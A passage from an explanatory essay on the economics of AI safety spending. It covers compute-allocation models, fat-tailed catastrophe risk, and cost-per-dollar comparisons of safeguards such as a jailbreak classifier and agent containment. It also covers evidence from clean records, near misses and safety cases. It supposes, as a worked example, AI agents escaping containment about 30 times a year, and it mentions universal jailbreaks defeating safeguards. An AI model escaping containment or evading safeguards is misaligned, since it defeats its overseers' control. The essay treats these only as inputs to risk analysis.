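These figures support a very large *L* in the rule but are not evidence about *e*. They therefore imply "colossal" underinvestment only if more spending would reduce the risk, which Growiec and Prettner assume when they call for more research.

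### What a lab could do with its computing power

In Gan's model of how a single lab divides its computing power, safety research builds up knowledge that does lower the danger at every later stage. The model uses the same 18-month path to AI better than any human expert, and the same 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, as his model of competing labs. The lab starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers.

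If the lab raises safety's share of computing power to 14.8% throughout and takes the extra from customers, the risk falls to about 58%. If it does most of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power on safety and returns to 5% halfway through. Working early is better because the knowledge helps for longer, and customers lose less while the models are weaker. With a starting risk of 25%, the same approach lowers the risk to 14%.

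Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Larger sacrifices buy less and less:

| Customer services given up | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 30% |

The step from 5% to 14.8% implies an *e* of roughly a quarter, more than a hundred times the 0.002 at which present spending would be right for a 1% risk. But Gan built this effectiveness into the model by setting the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would cut the AI Futures Project's 75% to 40%. He writes that the model's numbers "are not estimates", and he chose the 25% as a lower case for comparison.

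The result also depends on the danger ending once the lab reaches its goal. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant safety share paid for by customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

Gan's model is more useful for deciding where the computing power should come from. Taking it from capability research delays better models and the moment when the lab can turn its research chips over to customers. That delay makes research an expensive source when it uses little of the lab's computing power. When research uses more than about 64%, each percentage point taken from it delays the lab less, and research becomes the cheaper source. According to Anthropic's prospectus, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that went to free users and internal work, so its research share could still be below 64%.

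### When the worst case dominates the sum

In all these calculations, someone picks one catastrophe and gives it a probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion, and a 0.01% chance of losing $100 trillion. Each possibility adds $10 billion to the expected loss, and so would every larger one if the pattern continued. If disasters ten times as large were a fifth as likely instead of a tenth, each larger disaster would add twice as much as the one before. Statisticians call such a risk fat-tailed.

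Weitzman argued that a short record can't rule out extreme outcomes, so estimates of risk have fat tails. He also assumed that each further loss hurts people more as they get poorer. Under his "dismal theorem", these assumptions together can make the expected harm infinite, so that society should pay almost anything to avoid the risk. He thought that in practice the answer depends on how an analyst values the end of civilisation, which ordinary cost-benefit studies barely discuss.

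William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the result requires both a very fat tail and a harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Jones avoids the infinity by putting a finite value on a life. Weitzman's point still matters for AI, because leaving out extinction, or capping the loss at a few trillion dollars, determines much of a study's answer.

Taken literally, the theorem would also justify unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes, engineered viruses and nuclear war. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes: The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis* (2015) that a society facing several such dangers can't judge each one separately. It may be right to prevent some and accept others, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost if it were the only project.

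For example, suppose there are five equal dangers. People would give up 50% of their consumption to remove any one, and removing one costs 30%, so each project looks worthwhile on its own. But with the degree of risk aversion that Jones uses, Martin and Pindyck's formula shows that it is best to remove only two. Two projects leave people with 49% of their original consumption, and a third would take 30% of what remains.

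The interaction nearly disappears when projects are cheap, as with five that each cost 0.1% of consumption. Spending $34 billion a year on AI safety would therefore not crowd out work on pandemics. But we can't add Growiec and Prettner's figure for willingness to pay for AI safety to similar figures for other dangers and treat the total as a budget.

### Low returns, discounting and scarce researchers

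The case for spending more than today is stronger than the case for any particular amount. The case for spending more also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the estimates Growiec and Prettner collect differ enormously. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period and counts only American lives. The last column gives the *e* above which spending more than $7 billion a year would be worthwhile.

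| Estimate of AI extinction risk | Expected loss per year | Break-even *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in ten years (Jones's baseline) | $3.4 trillion | 0.002 |
| 3% by 2100 (the forecasting site Metaculus) | $1.4 trillion | 0.005 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | $170 billion | 0.04 |
| 0.01% by 2100 (the upper end for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer) | $4.5 billion | 1.5 |

On Jones's or Metaculus's estimate, more spending is worthwhile even if safety work is very ineffective. On the superforecasters' estimate, a 10% rise in spending ($700 million) has to remove 0.4% of the remaining risk to break even, which is plausible but far from certain. If LeCun is right, present spending is already enough for this danger, because doubling it would have to cut the risk by almost two thirds to be worthwhile. Counting lives outside the United States would lower all four break-even values, and counting smaller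 disasters would add to the expected loss.

The argument can still fail at a 1% risk if *e* is very small. In Jones's baseline, *e* at present spending is about 0.0008, less than half the break-even value, so the corrected answer is zero. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest that this value is too pessimistic for containment, where cheap precautions were missing. They are much weaker evidence about whether money can solve the alignment of systems far more capable than today's.

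Discounting matters much only if the danger is distant. A 5% annual rate reduces the value of preventing a disaster in ten years by about 40%, which raises the break-even *e* in Jones's case from 0.002 to a little over 0.003. For a disaster fifty years away, the break-even value rises more than elevenfold. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that, to avoid certain extinction in 100 years, people would give up 92% of consumption each year at a 3% discount rate but only 27% at 5%. Discounting is therefore a good reason to spend less now if dangerous AI is expected in the 2070s, but not if it is expected in the 2030s.

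A shortage of trained people is a more practical objection. If four fifths of each extra dollar only raised the pay of researchers who already work on safety, an *e* of 0.01 for the work would become 0.002 for the money, the break-even value in Jones's case. Higher pay would eventually attract more people, but training them takes years. Companies can move chips to safety work much faster. Even so, Gan's best schedule requires a lab to use about seven times as much computing for safety at the start, and it is doubtful that any lab has enough good experiments ready to use it.

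The shortage is a reason to increase spending gradually. A budget of $7 billion that grew 50% a year would reach $34 billion in about four years, well within the decade in Jones's baseline.

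## Estimating the value of one more safeguard

A company that decides to spend more on safety can compare possible safeguards by estimating how much harm each would prevent per dollar. These estimates are hard to make because the worst harms have rarely or never happened.

### The calculation

1. Name the route to harm precisely enough to see which step the safeguard interrupts. "Biological misuse" is too vague, but "a novice uses the chatbot to plan and troubleshoot making a virus" will do.
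2. Estimate the yearly probability (*p*) that someone completes the route despite the existing safeguards, and the size of the harm (*L*). Multiplying them gives the expected loss.
3. Estimate the share of attempts that the new safeguard would stop (*b*). If attackers keep trying, this is the share who never get through, which can be much lower than the share of single requests blocked.
4. Estimate the share of blocked users who would get equally good help elsewhere (*s*).
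5. Add up the direct cost (*C*), such as staff and computing power.
6. Add the lost legitimate use (*W*), which is the number of extra wrongful refusals multiplied by what each one costs the user.

The harm prevented in a year is *p* × *L* × *b* × (1 − *s*). The safeguard is worth buying if this exceeds *C* + *W*, and dividing it by *C* + *W* gives the return per dollar.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company can buy either of two safeguards. Patch A is a classifier against a newly reported jailbreak. It costs $3 million to build and run, and it wrongly refuses 600,000 more requests a year. If each refusal costs a user $20 of time, that adds $12 million. Containment B seals off and monitors the networks where the company tests its agents.

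| | Patch A, most blocked users go elsewhere | Patch A, few go elsewhere | Containment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Share the safeguard stops | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Blocked users who go elsewhere | 90% | 10% | Does not apply |
| Harm prevented | $5 million | $45 million | $100 million |
| Cost, including wrongful refusals | $15 million | $15 million | $50 million |
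| Return per dollar | $0.33 | $3 | $2 |

The patch covers its cost if fewer than 70% of blocked users go elsewhere, and it returns more per dollar than containment if fewer than 40% do. The company therefore only needs to know whether the share is below 40%, between 40% and 70%, or above 70%.

Return per dollar is the right guide when money is short. In the favourable case, both safeguards are worth buying, and containment has the larger net gain, at $50 million compared with $30 million for the patch.

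A safety team might also get the wrong answer by counting only its own budget. Even in the unfavourable case, the patch prevents $5 million of harm for $3 million of company money, or $1.67 per dollar. The other $12 million of the cost falls on users, so a team that ignored them would go ahead with a patch that costs $15 million in total to prevent $5 million of harm.

### Why a clean record proves little

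Safeguards against rare disasters can't be compared reliably by counting the disasters that follow each one, so their value has to be estimated. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. A record of *n* trials without an event is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 3/*n*.

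*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

The space shuttle shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. It flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in 1986. For a sample that small, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 12% on the chance of a loss, or one flight in eight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 and its engineers at about 1 in 100. The 24 flights were consistent with both estimates. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

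It would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that its yearly chance is below 0.1%, and even longer to show that a new filter had halved that chance.

Stress tests provide many more trials, and the same rule works for hours of testing. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier design without finding a universal jailbreak, but the true rate could still be about one every 580 hours. That is far better than the first design's average of 27 hours, but the limit applies only to similar attackers using similar methods.

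### Near misses

Safety engineers often study near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These are more common than disasters, so they provide more data. In the 1930s the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries occur for every major injury. People came to call this a law, but *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care, points out that it was "only an estimate". A later study of about 1.75 million accidents found roughly 600 near misses for each serious injury.

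Suppose AI agents escape containment 30 times a year. If one escape in 300 ends in major harm, we should expect such harm about once every ten years, and if one in 600 does, about once every twenty years. Nobody knows this ratio for AI, even roughly, so near misses are a poor way to estimate *p*.

They are more useful for estimating *b*. If better containment cuts escapes from 30 a year to 15, it has probably removed a good part of the risk, whatever the ratio. It may have removed less than half, because the easiest escapes to prevent could also be the least dangerous.

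Near misses help only if someone records them and takes them seriously. Hot gas had damaged the space shuttle's rubber O-ring seals on several flights before Challenger, but NASA kept flying. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, cites the engineers' ignored warnings as an example of a failure to watch for unlikely disasters. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who found that AI near misses are not well documented. Some participants suggested copying the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs to let people in aviation report problems without going to their regulator.

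### Break-even probabilities

An analyst who can't estimate *p* can calculate how large it would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself:

break-even *p* = (*C* + *W*) / (*L* × *b* × (1 − *s*))

Suppose the harm that Patch A guards against would cost $10 billion. The patch breaks even at a yearly probability of harm of 3% if 90% of blocked users go elsewhere, and at 0.33% if only 10% do. The analyst then only has to judge whether the true probability is above or below the break-even figure, which is often much easier than estimating it.

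Before the 2005 disaster, the US Army Corps of Engineers put the yearly risk of a flood in New Orleans at 0.33%. Posner (2008) points out in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that this adds up to almost 10% over thirty years.

Posner also worked backwards from a budget to the probability it implies. According to Reason magazine's account of one of his talks, he considered a biological attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implied a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher, though he didn't say how much.

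This inference assumes that the $2 billion removes the whole risk. If the money removes only a tenth of the risk, the same budget makes sense at a probability of 1 in 50,000. The inference also doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve.

The break-even method can also roughly test whether a biology filter is worth tightening again. At $10 million per life, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion. If the risk from unfiltered models climbs over four years and open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, perfect filters on every closed model would cut the yearly risk of such an epidemic by about 0.08 percentage points, worth $800 million a year.

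The invented filter that screened 10 million requests a month caught four more malicious requests in every hundred after tightening and wrongly refused 1.8 million more legitimate ones a year. Suppose those 10 million requests were the whole market, and that the risk falls in proportion to the malicious requests caught. The tightening is then worth $32 million a year and costs users $36 million at $20 per refusal, so it roughly breaks even. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

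| Assumption | Harm prevented per year | Cost of wrongful refusals per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $32 million | $36 million |
| The risk climbs over two years instead of four | $64 million | $36 million |
| The epidemic kills 500,000 people | $160 million | $36 million |
| Each wrongful refusal costs $50 | $32 million | $90 million |
| Vetting spares four fifths of the users affected | $32 million | $7 million |
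| An equally capable rival model is easy to jailbreak | Close to zero | $36 million |

The inputs are too uncertain to settle whether any real filter is too strict. Still, vetting users makes tightening a filter worthwhile under most of the other assumptions, as long as attackers can't pass the vetting. Tightening is worthless when a rival is badly protected, whatever the other assumptions.

### Risk models

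More elaborate models break *p* and *L* into parts that experts can estimate separately. The nuclear industry began doing this on a large scale with the American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts divided a severe accident into component failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. It estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The starting values come from past attacks, and experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers used an AI system that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

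Small changes in several factors can multiply into a large change in total cost. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The total is $10 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $24 million. A safeguard that kept half the groups from getting that help would prevent about $7 million of the extra $14 million.

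For seven of the nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues' models showed more expected damage with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. But they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and their method shows why. They asked 43 security specialists for help, and nine agreed. Each made about 50 estimates, with ranges, for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without noticing.

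For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model play several experts. In the scenario that both the humans and the AI estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the rise in total damage could be more than ten times the AI's.

Murray and colleagues also left safeguards out of their model, reasoning that determined attackers can currently get past most of them. They suggest adding a factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. That factor depends on *b* and *s*, so once someone had measured it, a model like theirs could be used to compare safeguards.

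### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could build one from stress tests. Specialists try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, then estimates how many attackers would give up.

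Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers for a dangerous project and can use 20 a week. The project takes five weeks with an unprotected assistant, or fifteen if getting the answers past safeguards adds ten weeks. Perhaps 40% of novices would persist for five weeks but only 5% for fifteen. If there are two attempts a year, each novice who finishes has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster costs $1 trillion, the safeguards reduce the expected annual loss from $800 million to $100 million.

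Clymer and colleagues then compare the result with the risk if the assistant didn't exist. If 10% of novices would have finished the project anyway, using other models or textbooks, the expected loss without the assistant would be $200 million. Safeguards could therefore prevent at most $600 million of the $800 million expected loss.

The same approach can show how quickly a developer must react when a safeguard fails. In one simulation with example settings, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because dangerous projects take time. A developer that could repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would stay below the limit. For slow projects like these, fast repair can replace some of the hardening. Clymer and colleagues warn that this doesn't work for harms that a person could cause within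 days or with only a few answers.

They call their uplift calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. They warn that a developer who allows for this uncertainty by assuming the worst at each step risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

### Objections to the numbers

Many people distrust these estimates because the probabilities are guesses. When someone in a 2005 online chat remarked that cars were surely a greater danger than terrorists, Posner himself asked how anyone could know that. *Posner forgets himself again* (2005), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accused him of abandoning the methods that had made him famous.

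Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, as insurers can with flood models. But a company that refuses to estimate the probability of catastrophe still has to set a safeguards budget, and that budget will make sense only for some probabilities. If the company writes down its guess, others can at least dispute it.

Guesses can also be good enough to rank options. If the true expected losses are a third of the estimates for both Patch A and Containment B, then in the favourable case the patch returns $1 per dollar and containment returns $0.67. The patch still ranks first, although containment is no longer worth its cost. Jackson and colleagues likewise argue that two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same safeguard first. The ranking is much less reliable when the errors differ between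 options, as they well might when one safeguard addresses viruses and the other runaway agents.

A more technical problem is that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified". An attacker with a 60% chance of success at each of ten independent steps has a 0.6% chance of completing them all, but if one jailbreak works either at every step or at none, the chance is 60%. Safeguards can fail together too. Two layers that each fail 10% of the time both fail 1% of the time if they are independent. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, perhaps because the same staff configured both, both fail 5% of the time.

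Risk models that list particular routes to harm miss the routes nobody has thought of, so many workshop participants saw current estimates as lower limits on the risk. The omission probably biases comparisons of safeguards towards patches that close one known gap and against containment and monitoring, which can stop unforeseen behaviour.

Attackers also adapt, so *b* falls over time. Suppose Patch A stops half of attempts at first but loses half its effect every six months as people find ways round it. Over the first year it stops about 27% of attempts on average, and its return in the favourable case drops from $3 to $1.60 per dollar. The cost to honest users doesn't fall in the same way. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a study of attempts to police AI use in academic publishing, warns that sophisticated users can adapt to a control while ordinary users are still harmed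 by its mistakes.

Even a safeguard that experts can easily remove may be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the safeguards that developers build into open-weight models. These safeguards deter some opportunistic users, who wouldn't bother to remove them, but they also slow down some defenders. In the model, they are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work and other benefits they prevent.

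Finally, a single estimate leaves out the value of learning more before deciding. Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that 90% or 10% of the users blocked by Patch A would go elsewhere. If it buys the patch now, it prevents $25 million of harm on average for $15 million, a gain of $10 million. If it first found out which figure was right, it would buy the patch only if the figure was 10%, gaining $30 million in that case and $15 million on average. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 million to find out, and asking specialists to try the blocked requests on a few rival models would cost far less.

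The estimate can also go out of date. Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. Within months, a single open-weight release could raise the share of blocked users who go elsewhere from 10% to 90%, and a patch that had been the best use of money would no longer be worth funding.
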